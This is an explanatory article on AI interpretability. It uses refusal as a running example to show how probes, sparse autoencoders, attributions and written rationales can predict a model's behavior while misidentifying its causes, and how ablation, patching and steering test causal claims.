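# Explanations That Predict a Model's Behavior but Misidentify Its Causes

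## The four kinds of explanation and the interventions that test them

An explanation of an AI model's behavior can predict that behavior accurately and still be wrong about its cause. This problem belongs to interpretability, the study of how trained models arrive at their outputs, and it matters in AI safety because developers use such explanations both to monitor models and to repair them. Monitoring requires accurate predictions, but engineers repairing a model need to know the cause, because changing something that merely accompanies the behavior leaves the behavior as it was.

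Suppose a chat model refuses dangerous requests, as its developer wants, but also refuses to tell a nurse what dose of paracetamol harms the liver. An engineer records the numbers inside the model while it reads a thousand prompts, some of which it refuses, and fits a simple formula that predicts refusal from those numbers. The formula is correct on 97% of new prompts. It relies on one pattern in the numbers, so the engineer concludes that this pattern makes the model refuse. But when the engineer deletes the pattern wherever it occurs and runs the model again, the model still refuses to answer the nurse.

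The pattern predicted refusals accurately, but it may be only a correlate, meaning that it varies with refusals without producing them. It may track alarming words such as "overdose", which appear in most of the prompts the model refuses, while the refusals depend on something else. Or the pattern may produce refusals, and a second route through the model took over once the engineer deleted it. Neither the accuracy figure nor the one failed edit is enough to tell which explanation is right. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) also uses refusal as an example and makes the same distinction. A successful forecast shows that refusal is decodable at some layer, meaning that a formula can predict it from the numbers there, but leaves open whether that layer computes refusal.

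The case raises the general question of what further evidence shows that an explanation identifies a cause, and when accurate prediction is enough without that evidence. Predictive fidelity is how well an explanation predicts a model's outputs or internal states on a stated set of inputs. Causal validity is whether changing the proposed cause, with everything else held fixed, changes the behavior in the way the explanation implies.

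### Activations and the residual stream

A language model predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Every layer computes an update and adds it to the list it received. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step for one layer as a plain sum:

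new list = old list + attention update + MLP update

The attention update brings in information from other positions in the text. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that transforms the information at each position separately. All the layers add to the same running list, so researchers call it the residual stream and picture it as a channel that each layer reads from and writes to. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

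An activation is the list of numbers a network computes at one layer and position for one input. In Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, a residual-stream activation has 4,096 numbers (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, *Pretty Linear Liars*, 2026), so it can be treated as a point in a space with 4,096 axes. A direction in that space specifies how much to change each number relative to the others. Many interpretability researchers assume that a model encodes a concept as such a direction, which Barez and colleagues regard as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

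### Four tools and their causal readings

The engineer's formula was a linear probe, a weighted sum of an activation's numbers that a researcher fits to predict a property such as "the model will refuse" or "this statement is true":

score = w·h + b

Here h is the activation, w the list of weights and b a constant. In a toy example, a prompt that the model refuses produces the activation h = (4, 3), and the probe has w = (1, 2) and b = −4. The product w·h multiplies matching entries and adds the results, which gives 4 + 6 = 10. Adding b gives a score of 6, and a positive score predicts refusal. Someone who reads the probe causally claims that the model refuses because its activation lies far along w, and that it would have answered if w·h had been smaller. The fitting procedure doesn't support this claim, because it adjusts the weights until the scores match the labels, without using any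 information about what later layers do with the activation.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set:

h ≈ b + z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + …

Each direction f is a feature, each z is that feature's strength on the current input, and b is now a fixed baseline list. Training pushes the sum toward the original activation and penalizes using many features at once, so most strengths are zero on any given input. Barez and colleagues give four to eight features per number in the activation as standard for a model's middle layers, which would mean roughly 16,000 to 33,000 features for Llama-2-7B. A person, or more often another language model, reads the passages on which a feature is strongest and writes a label for it, such as "questions about poisons". If we treat that label as a causal explanation,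 an active feature means that the model refused the nurse because it represented her question as one about poison, and that it would have answered her without the feature.

A reward model gives a response a single score. Developers train it on comparisons between pairs of responses and then use its scores to train other models. Only differences between scores carry meaning, through the logistic function:

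chance that A is preferred to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1.1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 75%, and a lead of 2.2 raises it to 90%. The usual explanation of such a score is an attribution, which divides the output into contributions from parts of the input or the network. Suppose response A leads by 1.1 and an attribution assigns 0.8 of that lead to its polite opening. As a causal claim, this means that removing only the opening would lower A's score by 0.8 and its chance of being preferred from 75% to about 57%.

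The last kind of explanation is the rationale, the reasoning or explanation a language model writes before or after its answer, including the step-by-step working known as its chain of thought. A reader who interprets a rationale causally believes that the model reached its answer through the steps it wrote or because of the facts it mentioned. Reasoning written before the answer can influence it, because the model predicts the answer from text that includes the reasoning. But that text also includes the question, and the model may determine the answer from the question alone. An explanation written after the answer cannot have caused it, and can at best accurately describe what did.

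### How the interventions work

An intervention changes one thing and reruns the model. Researchers make some of these changes to activations and others to text.

Ablation removes a component, or its contribution, and reruns the model. The component may be a whole MLP, whose output the researcher overwrites with zeros or with its average over many inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, slightly prefer the average, on the ground that zero has no special meaning for an activation. To ablate only a probe's direction, the engineer subtracts the part of the activation that lies along w:

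h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w

To ablate an SAE feature, the researcher subtracts the feature's strength times its direction from the original activation. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) points out a problem with instead dropping the feature from the SAE's sum and inserting that sum into the model. The sum only approximates the activation, so this edit also removes everything the SAE failed to capture, which can itself change the behavior. If an ablation that removes only the intended part changes the behavior, the model needed that part on those inputs. If the behavior stays the same, the part may be irrelevant, or the model may have another part that can do the same job.

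Patching copies an activation, or part of one, from a run on one input into a run on another. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" as an example. The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and overwrites one activation with its saved counterpart. If this shifts the model's prediction from "Rome" toward "Paris", the patched site carries information about which landmark the prompt names, and later layers respond to it. The result doesn't show how the model handles anything the prompts share, such as the fact that both are English sentences about a location. Repeating the patch at each site maps where the difference between the prompts has an effect.

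Researchers also choose how much of an activation to copy. Whole-state patching copies the entire activation at a site, without learning which part to copy. Emneby and colleagues use a narrower patch that copies only the component along one direction and leaves the rest of the receiving activation unchanged, so a change in behavior can be attributed to that direction. For reward models, the training data already provide inputs for the two runs, because they pair a better response with a worse one. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, patches between these two runs.

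Steering needs no second input. The researcher adds a chosen direction v, multiplied by a strength α, to the activation while the model writes:

h′ = h + αv

The direction may be a probe's weights, an SAE feature, or the difference between the average activations on two sets of prompts. If refusals become more frequent as α rises, and a random direction of the same length has no such effect, then steering along v changes refusal under the test conditions. Joshi and colleagues call the result a control handle. The test does not establish whether the model uses v to control refusal when it isn't being steered, because steering can also work through a pathway that ordinary inputs do not activate.

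The table shows how the edits differ on the toy activation. The engineer edits the refused prompt's activation, (4, 3), and takes the values for the patches from an answered prompt's activation, (3, −1).

| Edit | Activation afterwards | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 3) | 6 |
| Ablate the direction w | (2, −1) | −4 |
| Patch the component along w | (2.2, −0.6) | −3 |
| Patch the whole activation | (3, −1) | −3 |
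| Steer along w with α = −3 | (1, −3) | −9 |

Every edit changes the probe's prediction from refusal to compliance, but that follows from arithmetic and isn't evidence about the model. The engineer gets evidence by running the later layers on the edited activation and reading what the model writes, which is the step where the opening case went wrong.

Researchers can edit text without access to the model's internals. A counterfactual rewrite is an edited text meant to differ from the original in only one attribute. To test the attribution above, a researcher deletes the polite opening, keeps the rest of the response word for word, and scores both versions. A drop of 0.8 confirms the attribution for that response, provided the rewrite changed nothing else that affects the score. Deleting the opening also shortens the response, so a careful researcher would also try a neutral opening of the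 same length. Rewriting a question can test a rationale in the same way. If a model writes that it advised against a drug because of the patient's age, the researcher changes the age and checks whether the advice changes. When an explanation follows the answer, the researcher edits the question, because editing the explanation cannot change an answer already given.

When a model writes its reasoning before its answer, the researcher can stop it before it answers, edit the reasoning, and let it continue from the altered text. The edit might introduce a wrong sum into a calculation or remove the second half of the reasoning. If the final answer follows the wrong sum, the model was using that step. Paraphrasing the reasoning is a useful control, because if the answer also changes when only the wording does, the model is responding to something other than the content. An unchanged answer is harder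 to interpret, because the model may have ignored its written steps or may have noticed the error and corrected it without saying so.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Ablation and patching can give opposite results for the same component, and both can be correct. A component is necessary for a behavior if removing it makes the behavior disappear, and sufficient if switching it on alone makes the behavior appear. Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with two tiny circuits, which are easy to apply to refusal.

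Suppose a model has a component A that responds to dangerous topics and a component B that responds to hostile wording, and it refuses whenever either is on. If an engineer removes A on a prompt that switches on both, the model still refuses because B is enough, so A is not necessary on that prompt. If the engineer patches A from a refused prompt into a harmless prompt that switches on neither, the model refuses, so A is sufficient. In a model that refuses only when both are on, removing A from the first prompt stops the refusal, but patching A alone into the harmless prompt does nothing. An engineer who ran only one of the two tests would miss A in one of these models, although A helps to produce refusals in both.

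The next table adds three ways a model might decide, including one with a third component, C. The middle column starts from a prompt where every component is on, and the right-hand column starts from one where every component is off.

| The model refuses when | Engineer removes A | Engineer adds A |
|---|---|---|
| A is on | Refusal stops | Refusal starts |
| A or B is on | Refusal continues | Refusal starts |
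| A and B are on | Refusal stops | No refusal |
| B is on, and A is a correlate | Refusal continues | No refusal |
| Any two of A, B and C are on | Refusal continues | No refusal |

The engineer in the opening case saw refusals continue after the deletion, which fits three of these five models. Adding the pattern to prompts that the model normally answers would help distinguish them. If refusals started, the pattern would be a real cause with a backup. If they did not, the pattern could be either a mere correlate or a real cause that works only in combination with another component. To tell those two apart, the engineer has to edit two components in one run, starting from the prompt that switches on all three, by switching B off and then checking whether removing A makes a difference. This takes a few minutes with three components, but in a real model the engineer does not know in advance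 which of thousands of components acts as B.

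## What it means to predict behavior and what it means to name its cause

An engineer who asks how often a model refuses when an activation h has a certain value could mean either of two rates. One is the rate of refusal among runs in which h happened to have that value. The other is the rate after the engineer sets h to that value. Statisticians write them as

p(refuse | h) and p(refuse | do(h))

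The bar means "given", and do() marks a value that someone imposed.

Predictive fidelity depends on the observed rate. It is the share of a stated set of inputs on which an explanation's forecast of refusal or compliance matches what the model does. Causal validity depends on the imposed rate, p(refuse | do(h)). An explanation that names h is causally valid if changing h changes this rate in the direction, and by the amount, that the explanation implies. The prompt and everything the network computes before h or in parallel with it must stay fixed, but the later layers must be free to respond, because otherwise the output could not change.

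### A keyword that predicts refusals without causing them

In a hypothetical test, a model receives 1,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and refuses exactly the harmful ones. The word "overdose" occurs in 90% of the harmful prompts and 10% of the harmless ones.

| | Contains the keyword | Lacks the keyword |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | 450 | 50 |
| Harmless, answered | 50 | 450 |

The explanation "it refuses because of the keyword" correctly predicts the model's behavior on 900 of the 1,000 prompts. In the observed data, p(refuse | keyword) is 450/500, or 0.9, and p(refuse | no keyword) is 0.1. A researcher then adds the keyword to every prompt that lacks it, without changing the request. The model still refuses the 500 harmful prompts and answers the other 500, so p(refuse | do(keyword)) is 0.5. Deleting the keyword everywhere also leaves every refusal unchanged, so the rate is again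 0.5.

The 90% figure depends on this set of prompts as well as on the model. Suppose a hospital adopts the model. Its nurses use the word in 90% of their harmless questions, while people with harmful requests have learned to avoid it and use it in only 10% of theirs. The keyword rule is now right on 100 prompts in 1,000, although the model hasn't changed. An explanation naming harmfulness would be right on every prompt in both sets.

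Researchers can sometimes calculate the imposed rate without editing anything. The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, gives the formula for a case in which a third variable z affects both x and y:

p(y | do(x)) = sum over z of p(y | x, z) × p(z)

Here x is the keyword, y is refusal and z is harmfulness. Among prompts with the keyword, the model refuses all the harmful ones and none of the harmless ones, so the sum is 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5, which matches the result from the edits. But the formula works only if nothing besides harmfulness affects both the keyword and refusal, and Pearl points out that we cannot confirm this from the observed data.

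### Three levels of causal question

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Association concerns what one observation reveals about another, such as what a symptom reveals about a disease. Intervention concerns what happens if someone acts, such as whether taking aspirin will cure a headache. Counterfactuals concern a single past case, such as whether the aspirin stopped this headache. Evidence from one level does not generally answer questions at a higher one. The table shows how Joshi and colleagues apply the levels to refusal. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse.

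| Level | Question about refusal | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do activations at this layer predict refusal? | Refusal is decodable at this layer | Whether the layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does editing these activations change how often the model refuses? | The edit changes refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether the edit works on new jailbreaks |
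| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where a jailbreak succeeded, what edit would have caused a refusal? | The edit would have caused a refusal in this run | Whether it would do so on other prompts |

More data at the first level, association, doesn't determine the answers at the second, intervention. *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023) presents the Causal Hierarchy Theorem as showing that any causal model that fits the observed associations has a rival that fits them equally well but predicts different effects of interventions. If the keyword example were changed so that the word occurred in every harmful prompt and no harmless one, a model that refused harmful requests and a model that refused any prompt containing the word would produce identical records, however many prompts the researcher collected. Adding the word to one harmless prompt would distinguish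 them, because only the second model would refuse it.

Counterfactuals are even harder to test in medicine, because a doctor cannot go back and withhold a drug from a patient who has taken it. They are easier to test in a neural network. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) treats one pass through a language model as a deterministic causal system whose only outside input is the prompt, so a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed.

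The system draws each token at random from the model's probabilities, so if a researcher edits the model and generates text again, the new text may differ only because the draws came out differently. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, remove this source of difference by treating each draw as a choice of the token with the highest sum of model score and random noise. They infer noise consistent with the original text, then use the same noise to generate a counterfactual text from the edited model. In GPT2-XL and Llama-3-8B, they found that edits aimed at one property, such as gender, also changed unrelated completions. The result depends on their choice of noise, since other ways of drawing tokens give the same probabilities but different counterfactuals.

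Joshi and colleagues are more cautious about the third level. They think most patching experiments remain at the second, because a counterfactual claim needs an explicit model of how the variables interact and which ones stay fixed. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because rerunning a deterministic network does establish what it would have output if certain numbers had been different, though not that changing those numbers amounts to changing "harmfulness", which is the explanation's usual claim.

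### What each method measures

The quantity a method measures is its estimand. A probe measures how well a property can be decoded from a model's activations, and an SAE estimates the set of features that best meets its training objective. An attribution measures how the output responds to a small change in the input, or how the output differs from its value at a baseline the researcher chose. Patching measures the average effect of replacing an activation, and activations at other sites may pass the same test. The estimand and the claim are mismatched when a researcher measures one of these quantities and makes a claim about another.

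Joshi and colleagues estimated how common such mismatches are by comparing the wording of claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. Of 185 claims they could score, 53.5% used wording that implied a higher level than the method could support. In 12.4%, the wording was two levels too high, typically because researchers had trained a probe and wrote that the model "encodes" a property. The rate was about the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't explain it.

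These figures call for some caution because language models coded the claims, and their agreement on how strong each claim was reached only 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The scheme also treats "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, although many researchers use the word to mean "is decodable from". When Joshi and colleagues stopped counting claims that rested only on conventional wording like this, the share fell to 47%. They present the study as a measure of how readers could be misled, and it does not assess whether the underlying experiments are sound.

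### A copy that nothing reads

The keyword stopped predicting the model's behavior as soon as a researcher edited the prompts. An explanation that cites a part inside the network can predict correctly through every such edit and still cite the wrong part as the cause. Suppose unit A is 1 when the prompt is harmful and 0 when it is harmless, and the output depends on A. Unit B copies A, so it predicts the output just as well, but no later part of the network uses B.

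| What the researcher does | A | B | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs a harmful prompt | 1 | 1 | Refuses |
| Rewrites the prompt to make it harmless | 0 | 0 | Answers |
| Runs the harmful prompt and sets A to 0 | 0 | 0 | Answers |
| Runs the harmful prompt and sets B to 0 | 1 | 0 | Refuses |

A probe on B correctly predicts whether the model will refuse on all 1,000 prompts. It stays correct in the hospital, where the keyword rule failed, and after any edit to a prompt, because an edit that changes A also changes B. Only the last row of the table shows that B does not cause refusal, since p(refuse | do(B = 1)) is 0.5, the model's usual refusal rate, while p(refuse | do(A = 1)) is 1.

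Editing prompts identified one cause, the harmfulness of the request, but that cause is in the input. A and B have the same value on every prompt, so no set of prompts can separate them. Finding a cause inside the network requires intervening there. B can therefore be used to monitor the model but not to repair it.

Real networks contain parts that behave like B. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer image model to count black shapes on a grid. The model keeps one activation for each patch of the image and one summary activation, from which it reads its answer. In the final layers, probes on the patches that contained shapes recovered the total count with over 90% accuracy, but replacing those activations with ones from an image with a different count left the answer unchanged. In the middle layers, probes on the same patches predicted the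 count poorly, but replacing the activation of a single patch could change the answer from one to two.

The summary activation showed a similar mismatch. Probes could recover the count from it by the middle layers, but patching it changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that information still flowing in from the image patches overrode the earlier edit. The model is small and the images are artificial, but *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports a comparable result in two-layer text models, where ablating the directions that predicted nesting depth had almost no effect.

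### How a correlate comes to look like a cause

Harmfulness is a common cause of the keyword and the refusals. Inside the network, unit A is likewise a common cause of B and the output. Joshi and colleagues give such a common cause as the standard rival explanation for an accurate probe, since an earlier layer may represent some other concept that affects both the activations under study and the refusal. New prompts from the same source won't reveal the problem, because the common cause affects them too. The researcher has to change the suspected part while holding the common cause fixed.

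An activation can also be a trace of a decision the model has already made. After a model writes "I can't help with that", its activations at later positions predict refusal almost perfectly because the refusal is already in the text. Editing those activations may change the rest of the reply, but it cannot change what caused the refusal. The activations patched at the final layer of the counting model may also be traces. If an activation predicts refusal before the first word of the reply, it can't be a trace of a refusal already written, but it may still be a trace of a decision made in an earlier layer.

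With enough candidate explanations, some will match the model's behavior by luck. Suppose an engineer searches 16,384 SAE features for one that is active on exactly the prompts the model refuses, out of a set of ten. If each feature were on or off at random with equal probability, it would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten outcomes, and about 16 features would match. Real features are off most of the time, so the exact number would differ, but the problem remains. It is also the easiest of these errors to catch, because each lucky feature would have the same 1 in 1,024 chance of matching on ten new prompts, so probably none would.

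Finally, a researcher can find a part of the model that affects the behavior and give it the wrong name. Joshi and colleagues describe a feature that someone labels "honesty" because it separates honest examples from dishonest ones. If the honest examples are also more formal, the label "formality" fits equally well. If ablating the feature changes the model's answers, the researcher knows that the feature affects them, but not whether it represents honesty or formality. To find out, the researcher needs examples in which honesty and formality don't occur together, such as truths told in slang and lies told in formal language.

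Even an accurate name for part of a model can mislead about what that part does. Ahmad and colleagues had four models judge statements true or false, and identified directions whose output promotes or suppresses words for truth and falsity. Some of these directions had no effect on the model's verdict, and others pushed against it.

### Real causes that a test misses

The opposite error is to dismiss a real cause because removing it does little. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a well-known case in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier researchers had traced this behavior to three attention heads, which are units within the attention update, and had found eight more that act as backups. The intact model scores the right name 2.57 higher than the wrong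 one. Removing the three main heads changes that lead by only 0.28, but removing them together with the backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

The backups are even easier to miss, since a fully dormant one does nothing until the main heads are gone. Gong and colleagues prove that, in the intact model, its activation, its influence on the output and the effect of removing it can all be identical to those of an irrelevant part. Their method ablates each remaining head twice, once with the main heads present and once with them removed, and ranks the heads by how much the effect grows. It ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model and 50% for guessing. This helps an engineer search thousands of components for backups, because the work grows with the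 number of components rather than the number of pairs, but the engineer needs to have identified the main components already.

Ahmad and colleagues doubt that such parts are dormant at all. In their account, many apparent backups are counterweights that push against the main signal all the time, and removing the signal relieves the pressure. To test this, they varied the strength of the main signal in steps, from its normal value (λ = 1) through none (λ = 0) to the value for the opposite answer (λ = −1), and measured what each later part contributed to the verdict. They fitted a straight line:

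contribution = own + γλ

For example, a part with own = 1 and γ = −2 contributes −1 in the normal model, opposing the verdict, and +1 once the signal is gone. If the part were a backup that switches on only when the signal fails, its contribution would stay flat as the signal weakened and then rise. Of the 81 directions that could be tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and lines fitted at three signal strengths closely predicted the contributions at strengths between them. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that could be reached followed the pattern, and all seven were counterweights.

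The straight-line result matters for the definition of causal validity. Researchers can overwrite an activation with zero, its average, or its value from another prompt. These replacements differ in signal strength, and later parts of the model respond differently to each. A causal claim therefore has to state both where the researcher intervened and what value they used.

### Convincing explanations and close imitations

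People often judge an explanation by whether it sounds right. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call this plausibility and separate it from faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning. They imagine a system that explains each answer by highlighting words in the input. When the answer is right it highlights random content words, and when the answer is wrong it highlights random punctuation. Users find the content words more convincing, so they accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones. The highlights predict whether the model is correct, but they don't identify what it used to reach its answer.

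Human judgment is no substitute for an intervention when identifying what caused a model's output. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, deleted one sentence at a time from two models' written reasoning on simple arithmetic problems and had the model rewrite a later sentence. They then showed 80 people the later sentence with four earlier ones, exactly one of which had changed it when deleted. People chose the right one 29% of the time, against 25% for guessing. The task was unusual because the influential sentence could be a filler remark such as "let me break this down", and it concerned the next steps in the text, not the final answer. Still, the result shows that a reader's sense of which sentence led to which is a poor guide to what the model would write if a sentence were removed. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models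 with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that a persuasive explanation can hide a model's reliance on a spurious correlation.

A close imitation of a model is also easy to mistake for an account of its causes. A surrogate is a simple model trained to reproduce a network's outputs, and its fit to the network is a form of predictive fidelity. The keyword rule is a crude surrogate that agrees with the refusing model 90% of the time. Fit to the network is also separate from accuracy about the world, as *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) showed with data on medical insurance costs. A linear surrogate had an R² (the share of variation that a prediction accounts for) of 0.92 against the network's outputs but only 0.67 against the actual costs, where the network itself reached 0.87. The surrogate also predicted costs less accurately than a linear model trained directly on them, which reached 0.78.

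In a second experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices, leaving out the areas with the highest and lowest incomes. The surrogate's fit to the network was about 0.65 in both the middle income range and the top tenth. The surrogate predicted prices less accurately than the network in the middle range but more accurately in the top tenth. Someone who knew only the fit could not have told which to rely on in either group.

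## Information a linear probe can read and information the model uses

A linear probe can accurately predict a property that no later layer uses, as the probe on unit B does. It can also be accurate because it has memorized its labels and relies little on information from the model.

### Control tasks and amnesic probing

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorize. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then randomly assigned every word one of the same 45 part-of-speech tags, so "cat" might be tagged as an adverb wherever it occurred. They trained the same kinds of probe to predict these random tags. ELMo cannot represent these random assignments, so a probe can succeed at this control task only by memorizing each word's tag.

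A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer, which makes it a small neural network, reached 97.3% and 92.8%. The second probe's accuracy on the real tags is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, because the probe does almost as well on random tags. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can change which layer ranks higher. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second, possibly because individual words are easier to identify from the first layer.

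*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a baseline but criticizes the control task because it always gives a word like "love" the same tag, whereas in real language "love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others. Researchers have since adapted the control to other problems. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed this control.

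Control tasks help establish that the information comes from the activation. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether the model uses it by removing properties from the activations of BERT, a Google model that predicts words from their context. They fitted a probe, deleted the directions it used, fitted a new probe to what remained, and repeated this until a linear probe did barely better than always guessing the most common label. The procedure can delete hundreds of directions, which might harm any model, so they also deleted equal numbers of random directions. The intact model predicted 94% of words correctly.

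| Property | Probe accuracy | Words correct without the property | Words correct after random deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

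Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between a probe's accuracy for a property and the damage to BERT's word predictions when that property was removed. This is partly because they compared raw accuracies. Always guessing the most common label is right 86% of the time for named entities but only 11% of the time for grammatical relations. If we rank the six properties by how far the probe beats that guess, the rank correlation with the damage is about 0.77. Phrase boundaries are still a clear exception, since the probes beat guessing by about 25 points but BERT predicted words just as well without the information.

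### Removing too much and removing too little

The large drops in the table are weaker evidence than the absence of a drop for phrase boundaries. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the tests in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. In two of them, random deletions did more damage than targeted ones, so those drops were not evidence that BERT used the property. They then tried a gentler method, which deletes only the directions along which the classes' average activations differ. For grammatical relations, it deleted 41 directions, compared with 779 in the original procedure. Word accuracy fell to 79%, compared with 94% after 41 random deletions. BERT therefore seems to use grammatical relations, but much less than the original fall to 7% suggests.

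An edit should change all of the target property and nothing else. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) used separate probes to measure how well several methods meet each requirement in BERT. No method was reliable at every layer. Edits that replaced a property's value, for instance by changing a singular subject to plural, were more reliable than edits that tried to erase the property.

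Many researchers make a smaller edit and delete only the probe's own direction, as the engineer did with the refusal pattern. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) uses a two-number activation to show why this can fail. Suppose the model writes a value y twice, so that h = (y, y), and the probe happens to read the first number. Deleting that number leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second number just as accurately. If later layers read the first number, the model's performance collapses, and if they read the second, nothing changes. The activation still contains y in both cases, so neither result shows whether the model needs y.

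Jiang found the same thing in small networks trained on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. After Jiang deleted the probe's direction, a refitted probe was as accurate as the original in every configuration checked. In one pretrained model, deleting the probe's direction lowered task accuracy by only 0.02%, but deleting directions until no linear probe worked removed almost all of that accuracy. The engineer who saw refusals continue should therefore refit the probe on the edited activations. If it still predicts refusal, the edit did not remove the information, and the failed ablation is no reason to call the pattern a correlate.

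### Why an accurate probe can point the wrong way

Jiang's probe at least reads a real copy of the value. A probe can also put most of its weight on a direction that carries only noise, as Emneby and colleagues show for probes that predict a number, such as a year. They describe each activation by its coordinates along directions chosen so that the coordinates are uncorrelated across the data. The fitting procedure can then set the weight for each direction separately. Let z be an activation's coordinate along one direction and f the number to predict, both measured from their averages. The procedure picks the weight w that minimizes

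sum of (wz − f)² + λw²

The first term is the prediction error over the n examples. The second penalizes large weights, a practice known as regularization, and λ sets how heavily. With λ = 0 the method is ordinary least squares, and with a positive λ it is ridge regression. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero and dividing by n gives

weight = covariance / (variance + λ/n)

The covariance measures how the coordinate varies with the target, and the variance measures how much the coordinate varies. A direction can therefore get a large weight because its coordinate predicts the target well or hardly varies.

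Suppose a model uses one direction, along which activations vary widely, and ignores another, along which their standard deviation is only 0.01. The target has a standard deviation of 1 and is unrelated to the ignored direction. In a sample of 400 examples, the covariance between the target and the activations along the ignored direction is still rarely exactly zero. Its typical size is the product of the two standard deviations divided by √n, or 0.01 × 1 / 20 = 0.0005.

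| Direction | Variance | Covariance | Weight with λ = 0 | Weight with λ = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used by the model | 4 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.39 |
| Ignored by the model | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 5 | 0.005 |

Without the penalty, the probe gives the direction the model ignores more than twelve times the weight of the one it uses. This hardly affects the probe's predictions, because a weight of 5 on a coordinate that typically varies by 0.01 contributes only about 0.05, while the used direction contributes about 0.8. But patching along the probe's weights depends on their direction, which is 85° from the one the model uses. If two prompts differ by 4 along the used direction and agree along the ignored one, the patch moves the used coordinate by only 0.025. With a penalty of λ = 40, the probe points within 1° of the used direction, and the patch moves the coordinate by almost the full 4.

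### The birth-year test

Emneby and colleagues tested this in Llama-2-7B with 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19". They fitted probes to predict the person's birth year from the activation at the end of the name. They then patched along each probe's direction. For example, they patched from a run on someone born in the 1980s into a run on someone born in the 1920s and checked how close the model's predicted decade came to the 1980s. They compared the probes with distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a direction to patch by training on the effect of the patch.

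| Direction | Error in predicting birth year | Error after patching | Angle to the DAS direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unregularized probe | 0.07 | 13.7 | 85° |
| Ridge probe | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26° |
| DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

Both errors are mean squared errors, with prediction error measured in units where birth years have a variance of 1 and patching error in squared decades. The unregularized probe had the lowest prediction error, but its patching error was 13.7, the same as without patching. In decades, the model's prediction missed the target by about 3.7 with that probe, 2.7 with the ridge probe and 2.5 with DAS, so even the best direction gave only partial control.

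The prediction errors make the unregularized probe look more accurate than it is, because Emneby and colleagues fitted its 4,096 weights to only 8,000 examples and scored it on the same prompts. When they held out a fifth of the prompts for testing, its error rose to 0.38, compared with 0.28 for the ridge probe. Testing on new prompts would have exposed the problem in Llama, but not in their other test case, a small transformer trained on sequences from a simple random process. There, the unregularized probe had about a tenth of the ridge probe's error on held-out cases, yet steering with it had almost no effect.

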